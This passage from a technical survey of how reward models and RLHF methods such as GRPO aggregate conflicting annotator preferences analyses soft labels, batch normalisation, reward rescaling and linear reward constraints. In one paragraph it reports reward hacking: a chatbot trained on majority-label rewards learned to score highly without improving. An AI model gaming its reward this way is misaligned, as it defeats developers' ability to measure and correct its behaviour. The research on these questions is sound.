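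The theory assumes that the model can fit each pair separately. On new pairs, the model has to infer from the text whether people will disagree, and if it gives each response only a single score, the loss provides no direct way to distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It detected contested pairs better than chance and predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the ordinary models.

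Annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, by Zhang and colleagues' definition, which leaves out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, most disagreements came from differences in taste or ambiguous prompts, and a minority involved errors in the responses. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out examples with high disagreement.

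### Does the choice affect accuracy?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how agreement among annotators affects reward model accuracy. They used a dataset in which several people had compared the same summaries. On one pair, 22 annotators split evenly, while on another all 22 chose the same summary. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a range of agreement levels and one selected at random.

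The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. Selecting pairs by agreement also changed which qualities the models rewarded. Scores from the high-agreement model had a correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency and 0.51 with their ratings of relevance. For the model trained on a range of levels, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.74. However, this experiment varied which pairs entered the data and did not compare majority labels with separate ones.

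*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a social chatbot, came closer to that comparison. Three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained on unanimous pairs only, on all labels, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. For reward models that score each reply separately, accuracy on unanimous test pairs was 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 66.8% without this training, so conflicting labels evidently did little harm. But this test cannot show which voting rule a model follows, because Borda, Copeland and almost any other sensible rule pick the same reply when a pair is unanimous. When the researchers tested against one random label per pair, accuracy was about 60% or lower for every model.

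Fang and colleagues compared majority labels with *soft labels*, which record the share of annotators who preferred each response. With soft labels, the loss on a pair equals the average loss over its separate labels, so they lead to the same Borda result when every pair has equal weight. Soft labels differ from separate labels only in that a pair with five annotators no longer counts for more than a pair with three.

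The table gives results for models based on Llama 3.2 3B. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
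| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Neither kind of label consistently gave higher accuracy, but soft labels gave better probabilities on PPE-P. Both majority-label models were so overconfident that their Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the score of a model that always answers 50%.

Overconfidence may matter more once a developer trains a chatbot on the rewards. When Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models to choose the highest-reward response from several, soft and majority labels performed similarly. When they used the models for reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained on majority-label rewards soon got worse. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the chatbot found ways to score highly without improving. This is some evidence for keeping the vote shares, although another reward model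 judged the quality of the responses and the chatbot had only a billion parameters.

Soft labels can also come from a model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests averaging annotators' votes when a pair has several, and otherwise using probabilities from an AI judge or an existing reward model. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring more annotators, but a judge's probability is an estimate of how people would vote, and it reflects whatever voting rule shaped the judge's training.

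## How does normalising within a batch change whose preferences count?

For each update, an optimiser takes a small random batch of comparisons, averages the loss over that batch and adjusts the model slightly. The weight of one annotator's comparison can therefore depend on which other comparisons are in the same batch. Over many updates, the model settles near the scores that minimise the expected batch loss, so the voting rule depends on each comparison's average weight. That average can change with the batch size, which developers usually choose to suit their hardware.

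### Dividing by the number of pairs

Suppose each item in a batch is one annotator's ballot, and the code divides the total loss by the number of valid pairs in the batch. Ballots can differ in how many pairs they contain, because some annotators rank longer lists or because the developer drops ties. If ballot j contains k_j pairs, every pair in the batch gets a weight of

1 / Σ_j k_j.

With one ballot per batch, each pair's weight is one over the number of pairs on its ballot, so all ballots have the same total weight. In a very large batch, no single ballot changes the total number of pairs much, so all pairs have nearly the same weight and longer ballots count for more. If half the ballots rank nine responses (36 pairs) and half rank four (6 pairs), a long ballot has the same weight as a short one at a batch size of one, 2.1 times the weight at two, and 5.7 times at 32, approaching 6 times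 as the batch grows.

Normalising within a batch can change the winner. In the earlier election with ties, dropping the ties left 60 annotators with two pairs each and 40 with three. A won when every pair had equal weight, and B won when every annotator had equal weight. A pair from one of the 60 has 1.5 times the weight of a pair from one of the 40 when batches contain one ballot, and 1.23 times when they contain two. B needs a ratio above about 1.24 to win, so it wins with one ballot per batch, and A wins with two or more.

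Splitting a batch across several processors, averaging on each one and then averaging the results has the same effect as using a smaller batch. Dividing by a constant, such as the expected number of pairs per batch, makes a comparison's weight independent of the other comparisons in its batch.

### Averaging per annotator inside a batch

Averaging per annotator within each random batch is easier to code than doing so over the whole dataset, but it does not always give everyone an equal vote.

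Suppose an annotator supplies a share s of all comparisons and a batch contains m of them. The annotator is missing from the batch with probability (1 − s)^m. When present, they get one equal share of that batch, however many comparisons they have in it. If the number of annotators per batch stays roughly constant, their average weight is proportional to

1 − (1 − s)^m.

At m = 1 this equals s, which gives per-comparison averaging. As m grows it approaches 1 for everyone, which gives per-annotator averaging. The table shows how much more weight a prolific annotator has than an occasional one. Its last two columns use the earlier version of the running example, in which the ten annotators who rank A, C, B each make ten times as many comparisons as each of the other annotators.

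| Comparisons per batch | Ratio for shares of 50% and 0.5% | Ratio in the running example | Winner in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | A |
| 8 | 25 | 8.5 | A |
| 64 | 3.6 | 3.4 | A |
| 512 | 1.1 | 1.1 | B |

A wins only if the ratio is above 2.4, so the winner changes at a batch size of about 100. Two developers with the same data and the same loss function could get different winners because one has more memory.

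The formula also assumes random batches. If the data are sorted so that each batch comes from a single annotator, averaging per annotator within the batch has no effect, and annotators whose data fill more batches have more influence. Fixed weights computed from the whole dataset avoid both problems.

### What GRPO does to a reward

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of normalisation, which applies to rewards instead of comparisons. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It then gives response i an *advantage* of

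A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The optimiser makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward does not change the advantages.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the stationary policies of this process. Subtracting the mean has much less effect than dividing by the standard deviation, because by itself it only multiplies the average-reward objective by 1 − 1/G.

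In a group of two responses, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that gap. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, however small or large the gap is. A response's expected advantage is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn from the current model minus the probability that it loses, so the objective depends only on pairwise votes.

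In a very large group, the advantage is the reward minus its average, divided by the spread of rewards under the current model. All responses to a prompt share this divisor, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. But the spread shrinks as the model concentrates on one response, which makes the penalty for drifting from the starting model weaker relative to the reward.

Ordinary RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β). Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO instead divides the starting probability by 1 − A/β, where A is the response's expected advantage. The table compares the results for a prompt with only two possible responses, both equally likely under the starting model. The rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on that pair, and β is 0.1.

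| Annotators' split | Reward gap | Winner's probability, ordinary RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.04 | 60% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 98% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | over 99.9% | 95% | 99.8% |

GRPO therefore discards the margin much as majority labels do, but at a later stage. A developer who trains a reward model on every label to capture how close each vote was can still lose that information during reinforcement learning.

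### When would GRPO choose A?

If the rewards come from the standard reward model, GRPO favours B in the running example. That model always scores B above A, so B wins every group of two that contains both. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a widely used training library. At that value, if the starting model produces all three responses equally often, the trained model would produce B about 97% of the time.

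The result can change if a new annotator is drawn for each group and scores both responses in it. B then beats A in only 49% of the groups that contain both, and GRPO uses the annotators' pairwise votes directly. A's expected advantage exceeds B's when C makes up less than one sample in 31, the same threshold as when a developer draws comparison pairs from the model. Here the model changes during training, so C becomes rarer and has less effect on how A and B compare.

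C's share depends on β, the strength of the drift penalty. With the same starting model, solving Vojnovic and Yun's equations gives A 52%, B 45% and C 3% at β = 0.04, and A 42%, B 52% and C 6% at β = 0.1. B overtakes A at a β of about 0.052. A weak penalty therefore favours A, the Condorcet winner, while a stronger one keeps C common enough that B's wins over it put B ahead.

So A wins only if GRPO uses the annotators' individual preferences. Once a reward model has combined the 100 rankings into one set of scores, changing the group size cannot recover the pairwise majorities.

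### Rescaling before or after adding

Developers often combine several rewards, which may represent different people or objectives. They can add the rewards and then normalise the total, or normalise each reward and then add them. Suppose one voter scores response X at 10 and Y at 0, and two voters score X at 0 and Y at 1.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 10 | 2 |
| Sum after rescaling each voter to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

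X wins if the voters' raw scores are added, but Y wins if each voter's scores are rescaled first. If GRPO normalises the raw totals, X still wins, because subtracting the mean from every total and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change their order.

The winner in the running example also depends on this choice. With the ratings given earlier, A had the highest average. If each annotator's lowest rating becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, B wins by 59.25 points to 57.75. The 40 annotators who rank B, C, A had used only the ratings from 2 to 4, and rescaling stretches their ratings to the same range as everyone else's.

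Economists call this rule *relative utilitarianism*. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. The weakened axioms differ mainly in allowing society's ranking to depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Aziz (2019) describes normalised utilities as a standard assumption in computational social choice in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*.

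Rescaling requires choosing which options define a person's best and worst. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare two choices. If the range covers only the options currently available, opinions about unavailable options cannot affect the result, but removing an option can reorder the rest. If it covers every possible option, making one unavailable does not reorder the rest, but opinions about unavailable options can affect the result. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as defined earlier, rules out both kinds of influence.

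Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce to show why the wider range can be better. Under one plan, four children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but a fifth child dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two plans set the scale, the first plan wins four votes to one. If the scale also includes possible plans under which each of the other children dies, one extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of their range, and the cure wins.

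Normalising each person's scores within a sampled group uses the narrower range, which depends on the responses the model happens to sample. In a group that contains only A and B, an annotator who rates them 5 and 1 gets the same normalised scores as one who rates them 4 and 3. So if the trained model has almost stopped producing C, normalising each annotator separately turns ratings back into a majority vote between A and B. In the earlier Pell Grant illustration, the model would then leave out the grant.

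The narrower range also lets bad responses affect the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting options that are worse for everyone, a problem Arrow had already seen. Suppose we add a response Z to the example above, and all three voters score it at −9. The two voters who favour Y now have normalised scores of 0.9 for X and 1 for Y. The totals become 2.8 for X and 2.47 for Y, so adding a response that everyone ranks last makes X the winner. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range gives the same reversal.

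### Normalising each reward separately

Some recent training methods normalise rewards before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within its group, adds the results and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. The paper gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. (The figure is 0.71, not 1, because the paper uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) GDPO gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two, so a unanimous preference can produce a stronger training signal than a single vote.

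GDPO doesn't always preserve more information than GRPO. Liu and colleagues also describe a group of three responses in which the first two pass one test and only the third passes the other. Every response's total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They expect GDPO to give one, but the two tests' normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel. The tests act as two opposed voters with equal influence, and they tie under either method.

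The usual argument for normalising rewards before summing them is that they differ in scale. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, warns that rewards with high variance can dominate a sum even when the developer gives every reward a substantial weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when rewards move in opposite directions, their total may barely vary, and dividing by this small spread magnifies noise.

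In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a scoring model rates each response from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. The developer adds the four scores with equal weights before GRPO normalises the total. Despite the equal weights, the quality that varies most among the sampled responses has the most effect on the total. In the smallest model, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70, while meaningfulness rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. This is consistent with safety having more influence, although safety also had more room to improve.

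Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. In the tool-use task, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness had a much wider range when the raw rewards were added. Across five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, it matched the gains in correctness, but the model did not learn the format. On competition mathematics, GDPO improved accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points while keeping more responses within the length limit.

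These results are good evidence that separate normalisation helps a model satisfy several checkable requirements at once, but they don't show that separate normalisation is fair to people who disagree. A model can learn to be both correct and well formatted, but no single response can be everyone's first choice in the running example.

Normalising each objective separately can also give one of them more influence than the developer intended. If a share p of the group passes a test, the normalised gap between passing and failing is 1/√(p(1 − p)). In a group of eight responses, the gap is 2 when four pass and about 3 when only one does. A reward that singles out one response therefore pushes harder on that response than a reward that divides the group evenly.

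### Which groups get a weaker signal?

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO neglects people whose preferences are very easy or very hard to satisfy. Suppose a response either satisfies a user or fails to, and the model succeeds with probability p. After normalisation, a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). The average size of the advantage is

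p · √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) · √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

User groups with pass rates of 10% or 90% get a signal of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for a group with a pass rate of 50%.

Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this imbalance rather than causing it. Subtracting the mean alone would give an average signal size of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at the extremes and 0.5 in the middle. The extreme groups would then get 36% of the middle group's signal, compared with 60% after the division.

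Wang and colleagues' remedy, Personalized GRPO, replaces each sampled group's mean and standard deviation with running figures for a cluster of similar users. In their example, this makes no difference if all prompts in a cluster have the same pass rate, because the cluster's mean and standard deviation then match those of a large sampled group. It matters when prompts within a cluster differ, because GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by that prompt's standard deviation, whereas the personalised version uses one divisor for the whole cluster. Prompts on which the choice of response matters more to a user therefore keep their larger influence, while clusters with different reward scales become comparable. This is close to relative utilitarianism between clusters, with the standard deviation in place of the range.

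The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. The model received a user's age group, gender, occupation and viewing history, and had to pick which of four films the user watched next. The researchers grouped users into ten clusters by their demographic details. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Personalized GRPO reached an accuracy of 65.77%, compared with 63.79% for GRPO. In a separate comparison, the figures were 75.7% and 71.9% respectively, a statistically significant difference. Random cluster labels produced no gain, so the improvement depended on grouping similar users.

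In the same comparison, a version that normalised by cluster within each batch reached 73.7%, which was not significantly better than GRPO. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rare clusters having too few samples in a batch to give a stable estimate of their spread. A running average over all of training avoids the problem.

MovieLens is only indirect evidence about conflicting preferences, because each question has one recorded answer and the prompt describes the user. The model can learn to give different users different films, so it doesn't have to favour one user's preferences over another's. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served clusters also narrowed only slightly, from 12.5 points under GRPO to 11.3 under the personalised version.

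In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for AI agents. They normalise a general quality reward within each group and a personal preference reward against a running record for each user, then add the two using weights the developer chooses. Normalising per user protects users whose scores are usually low or vary little, but the weights still determine how much personal preference matters relative to general quality.

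A very low pass rate can remove the signal altogether. If the model satisfies some users only 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight responses contain no success. The rewards in each of those groups are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the remaining groups, the average reward overstates how well the model does on hard prompts, so successes get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

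Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, before that division, the bias cancels out over all groups, including those with no signal, so it isn't evidence that subtracting the mean gives the wrong objective on average. But if a developer discards the groups with no signal and refills the batch, prompts with moderate pass rates are most likely to replace them, and users whom the model rarely satisfies lose influence.

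Large differences in pass rate are common in mixed training data. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any reinforcement learning, a model had an accuracy of 48% on physics and 16% on following instructions. Successes and failures have advantages of about the same size at 48%, but at 16% a success has an advantage of about 2.3 and a failure only −0.4, so a few lucky samples largely determine what the model learns.

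### When the reward depends on the rest of the group

Subtracting the mean is harmless on average when each reward depends only on its own response. It can change the objective when a reward also depends on the other responses in the group, for example because the developer wants varied answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO then credits a response with its own expected reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its effect on the total reward of the others, where K is the group size. Maximising the group's average reward would require adding that effect in full, whereas subtracting it rewards a response for lowering the others' rewards.

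They tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers that people in different countries gave. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that repeated answers would reproduce the country's distribution of opinion. If t(y) is the share of people who gave answer y, the reward for giving that answer was

2t(y) − share of the other responses that also gave y.

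The second term is meant to stop the model from always giving the most popular answer. In a group of two, however, it is the same for both responses, because it depends only on whether they match. Subtracting the mean therefore cancels it, and the model learns only that popular answers are better. If 51% of people chose A and 49% chose B, GRPO would train the model to answer A every time. The squared error, summed over the two answers, would be 0.49² + 0.49² = 0.48.

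The experimental results were close to this prediction. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and tested it on 510 unseen questions. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, and for 97% of the questions, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same. A corrected estimator, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

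With larger groups, of four or eight, GRPO's error fell to about 0.18, still more than twice that of the corrected version. By Gao and colleagues' formula, if 60% of people choose one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third, GRPO with groups of eight settles at 85% for the majority answer, 15% for the larger minority's and zero for the smaller's. The corrected version would reproduce the original shares, as random dictatorship does.

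This is strong evidence against using GRPO unchanged to represent a range of opinion, since the theory predicted the failure before the experiment. The problem arises when rewards depend on the rest of the group. An ordinary reward model doesn't create it, because it scores each response by itself. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't cause the failure, since the main experiment only subtracted the mean. Adding the division left the error for groups of two almost unchanged, at 0.51.

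## Do these properties survive when the reward model is constrained?

The derivations so far assume that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so raising one response's score also changes others. This can change the winner and break Pareto optimality, which the Borda count and the Copeland rule both satisfy when scores are unconstrained.

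Suppose the reward model in the running example takes only the length of each response as input, with A the longest, C the shortest and B halfway between. Its reward can only rise or fall steadily with length, so the only possible orders are A, B, C and C, B, A. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 300 comparisons then puts A ahead of B by 0.42, whereas without the length constraint it puts B ahead by 0.41. If B were the longest and A halfway between B and C, B would win.

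### Responses as points, voters as directions

Ge and colleagues call the general version of this setting *linear social choice*. Each response a is a point x_a, a list of d numbers (features) that describe it. The reward model has one weight per feature, collected in a vector θ, and its score is the weighted sum

r(a) = θ · x_a.

Each voter i also has a weight vector v_i and prefers a to b when v_i · (x_a − x_b) > 0. The voters and the reward are therefore all represented by directions in the same space, and each ranks responses by how far they lie along its direction. This describes a reward model in which only the last layer is trained on comparisons and the language model beneath it stays frozen. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the rest of the model as well, so the linear case is a convenient simplification.

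The constraint has no effect when there are few responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, barring coincidences such as three responses whose features lie on a line. Three responses therefore need only two features. But K responses to one prompt have K − 1 independent gaps between their scores. InstructGPT had about 33,000 prompts with at least four responses each, so its reward model had at least 99,000 gaps to fit. A linear reward can set at most d of them independently.

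### How a loss reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when every voter submits a complete ranking. This holds for any loss that can fall below its value for equal scores and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions.

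The construction starts with three responses whose features are (2, 1) for a, (1, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c. Suppose 60 annotators rank them a, b, c and 40 rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 60–40, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward gaps between neighbouring responses are both 0.27. The weights (0.27, 0) produce those gaps, so the best reward gives the second feature zero weight.

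Now we add a near-copy of each response: a′ at (1.9, 1), b′ at (0.9, 1) and c′ at (−0.1, 0.05). The copies of a and b keep the comparisons balanced, but the copy of c causes the problem. The 60 annotators care mostly about the second feature, and c′ is slightly better than c on it. The other 40 care only about having less of the first feature, and c′ has less of it than c.

| | Weights | Score of c | Score of c′ |
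|---|---|---|---|
| 60 annotators | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40 annotators | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Learned reward | (0.22, 0.09) | 0 | −0.02 |

All 100 annotators prefer c′, and the reward model prefers c. The larger group's ranking is also the majority ranking, so pairwise majority consistency fails as well. (The published proof gives the larger group weights of (1, 1), which would make it prefer c. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that this error is correctable, and the steeper weights in the table correct it.)

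The reversal happens because the 14 disputed comparisons determine almost all of θ. The two copies of c are so close together that ranking them correctly would barely reduce the loss. The harm can also be small, since at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds of c over c′ by only about 1.2. The reversal matters more when two responses have similar features but very different consequences, as in the earlier example of medical doses.

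Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduce the problem to a single voter. Let the voter's weights be (0.5, 1), and put a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so ranks them a, c, b. Require θ = (θ₁, θ₂) to have length one. The gaps the loss wants to widen are

- a over b: θ₁
- a over c: 1.1·θ₁ − 0.1·θ₂
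- c over b: 0.1·(θ₂ − θ₁).

The first two grow with θ₁. The third grows with θ₂, but only a tenth as fast. Minimizing the loss therefore puts nearly all of the available length into θ₁. The minimum is near (0.998, 0.056), which ranks the responses a, b, c. The total loss there is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for the voter's own direction, which gets all three comparisons right.

If θ could be any length, the optimiser could keep scaling up the voter's direction until the loss approached zero. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length as a budget, and observe that disagreement has a similar effect even without an explicit limit. When annotators split 60–40, a large reward gap produces a high loss on the 40% who disagree, so minimising the loss keeps θ short.

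### Do more flexible rewards escape?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both properties can still fail if the linear reward is replaced with a more flexible polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters.

The proof first fixes the polynomial's degree, k, and then uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. Two of them nearly coincide, and they are the only pair on which the voters agree. The others are placed so that one simple polynomial gives each of them exactly the score that would minimize the loss if scores were unconstrained. There are enough of these responses that no other polynomial of the same degree fits them all, and this one gets the unanimous pair wrong. Changing the polynomial enough to correct that pair would worsen its fit to the other responses.

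A similar argument works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have a suitable upper limit. It covers only Pareto optimality and needs a larger construction, with 27 responses for a width of two and 1,683 for a width of ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

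Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this matters even though 100 annotators are rarely unanimous, because the voters can instead be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Even if independent coin tosses decided which response each of three principles favored, all three would favor the same response in a quarter of pairs. A violation would then mean rewarding a response that is worse by every principle the developer wrote down.

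### Designing the dataset

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that better-balanced comparisons can restore Pareto optimality without a new loss. With linear rewards, a comparison of a with b matters only through the difference vector x_a − x_b. If these vectors all have the same length, their directions cover the space uniformly, and at least two voters differ, then every common convex loss satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared.

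The proof is geometric. When directions are uniform, no part of the space is special, so for a given length of θ, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's direction. Suppose θ ranks some unanimous pair wrongly, and let x be the direction that everyone prefers. Turning θ towards x without changing its length can reduce its angle to every voter's direction. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original θ was not the minimiser.

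Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two weighted voters in which the directions are uniform but the lengths are not, and Pareto optimality fails. Equal length is easy to arrange, since a developer can divide each difference by its length before computing the loss. Uniform coverage is much harder with thousands of features. Real comparisons probably cluster along a few directions, such as length or tone, and the features themselves move if the developer trains the whole model. The paper suggests measuring the imbalance, then reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, but it does not say how many would be enough. (The clone-robust weights described earlier balance the responses, whereas this remedy balances the differences between them.)

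Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with uniform data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51 voters share one direction and 49 share another, the property requires the reward to match the first direction exactly, and to switch to the second if two people change sides. Minimizing the loss instead gives a direction between the two, which many developers would prefer.

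### Enforcing the properties directly

Training on majority labels solves one of the two problems. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever some linear reward can reproduce the majority ranking. Scaling up such a reward brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, which is impossible for a reward that reverses a majority. Pareto optimality still fails, as it does for every rule that uses only majorities. The majorities may form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them, and majority labels don't show whether the vote on that pair was 51–49 or unanimous. Ge and colleagues' alternative, leximax Copeland, has to impose the unanimous pairs as a separate constraint.

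Nasipuri and colleagues drop the usual loss and write the desired properties as constraints. They give each response a score of θ · x_a plus a separate correction, and require the preferred response to score higher by a small margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, the method discards enough majority pairs to break them, but never a unanimous pair. It then minimizes the total correction plus a penalty for each comparison where θ alone falls short of the margin. The deployed model uses only θ, because a new response has no correction.

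They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements for people who disagree. In each of its 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 elections, represented each statement with 768 features from a general-purpose text encoder, and counted how many pairs the fitted θ reversed.

| | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
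|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, linear | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| New method | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The middle column makes Bradley–Terry look worse than it should, because a rule that resembles the Borda count will overrule some majorities even with free scores, and it was not designed to avoid this. The unanimous pairs show the effect of the constraint more clearly. With complete rankings and free scores, the Bradley–Terry loss would reverse none of them, so the 2.24% it did reverse are due to the constraint. The new method reversed only 0.44% with the same features, so a linear reward could have respected most of those pairs, and the Bradley–Terry loss reversed them because doing so improved the fit to others. Ge and colleagues predicted this failure, though its rate here is modest. These figures describe only the comparisons used for fitting and do not show which reward would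 do better on new statements.

### What a richer representation costs

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, studies the same constraint through the reward model's features. A reward model's *excess loss* is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a predictor free to match every tally. Dong and colleagues prove that this excess is exactly the sum of two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same, and the *agreement cost* comes from preferences that the features distinguish but that no single set of scores can fit. The same split applies to DPO.

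Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next by two votes to one. If the features cannot separate the first response from the third, both get the same score, and the model predicts an even split instead of the true two-to-one split. If the features separate all three, the model still cannot match the votes. Each two-to-one vote requires a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

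Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the first source of excess loss and tend to increase the second, so an intermediate number of features can be best. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, total excess loss was often lowest in that middle range.

The result is a good argument that richer features cannot remove disagreement, but a weak argument for making reward models coarser. In the three-response example, the best achievable excess loss is 0.057 per pair with either set of features, and the features change only which part it belongs to. More generally, if richer features keep every distinction that the coarser ones made, any reward built on the coarser features remains available, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. The intermediate optimum in the experiments must have come from something else, such as limited data or restrictions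 on how the model turned features into scores.

### How regularisation changes the rule

Developers regularise in two places. The first is the reward model, where a penalty discourages large scores or large weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a penalty on squared scores preserves the Borda order when scores are free. When rewards are linear, however, a penalty on the length of θ acts like the budget in the one-voter example, so it can reverse a preference even when all voters agree.

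The second is the drift penalty β in reinforcement learning. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that this penalty improves the voting properties of the maximal lottery, also called the von Neumann winner, whereas the Borda count still fails important ones.

The running example suggests why the two rules respond so differently. Standard RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, fixed in advance by the dataset. The usual regularised version of the maximal lottery multiplies it by e^(w/β), where w is the response's chance of beating a response drawn from the trained model. The table gives the odds of B over A at β = 0.04, assuming the starting model produces all the responses equally often.

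| | With C on the list | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF (Borda) | about 30,000 to 1 | 0.37 to 1 |
| Regularised maximal lottery | 0.79 to 1 | 0.78 to 1 |

Under the lottery, C matters only as often as the trained model still produces it, about once in 700 samples. Under Borda, C keeps its full influence on the rewards however rare it becomes, and no value of β changes whether A or B gets the higher reward.

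Regularisation also makes the lottery respond less abruptly to changes in annotators' preferences. Without it, A gets all the probability, and two annotators switching from A to B would move all of it to B. With β = 0.04, A gets 56% and B 44%, and the same switch would roughly exchange those shares. But a strong penalty can make the Condorcet winner lose its lead. At β = 0.1, C keeps about 4% of the probability, which is enough to put B slightly ahead of A. Pareto optimality also has to be reinterpreted, because a response that everyone prefers gains more than its rival but may still be less common if it started far behind. Whether regularisation is an improvement depends partly on how we adapt the properties to a rule that has a starting point.

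### Are large reward models flexible enough?

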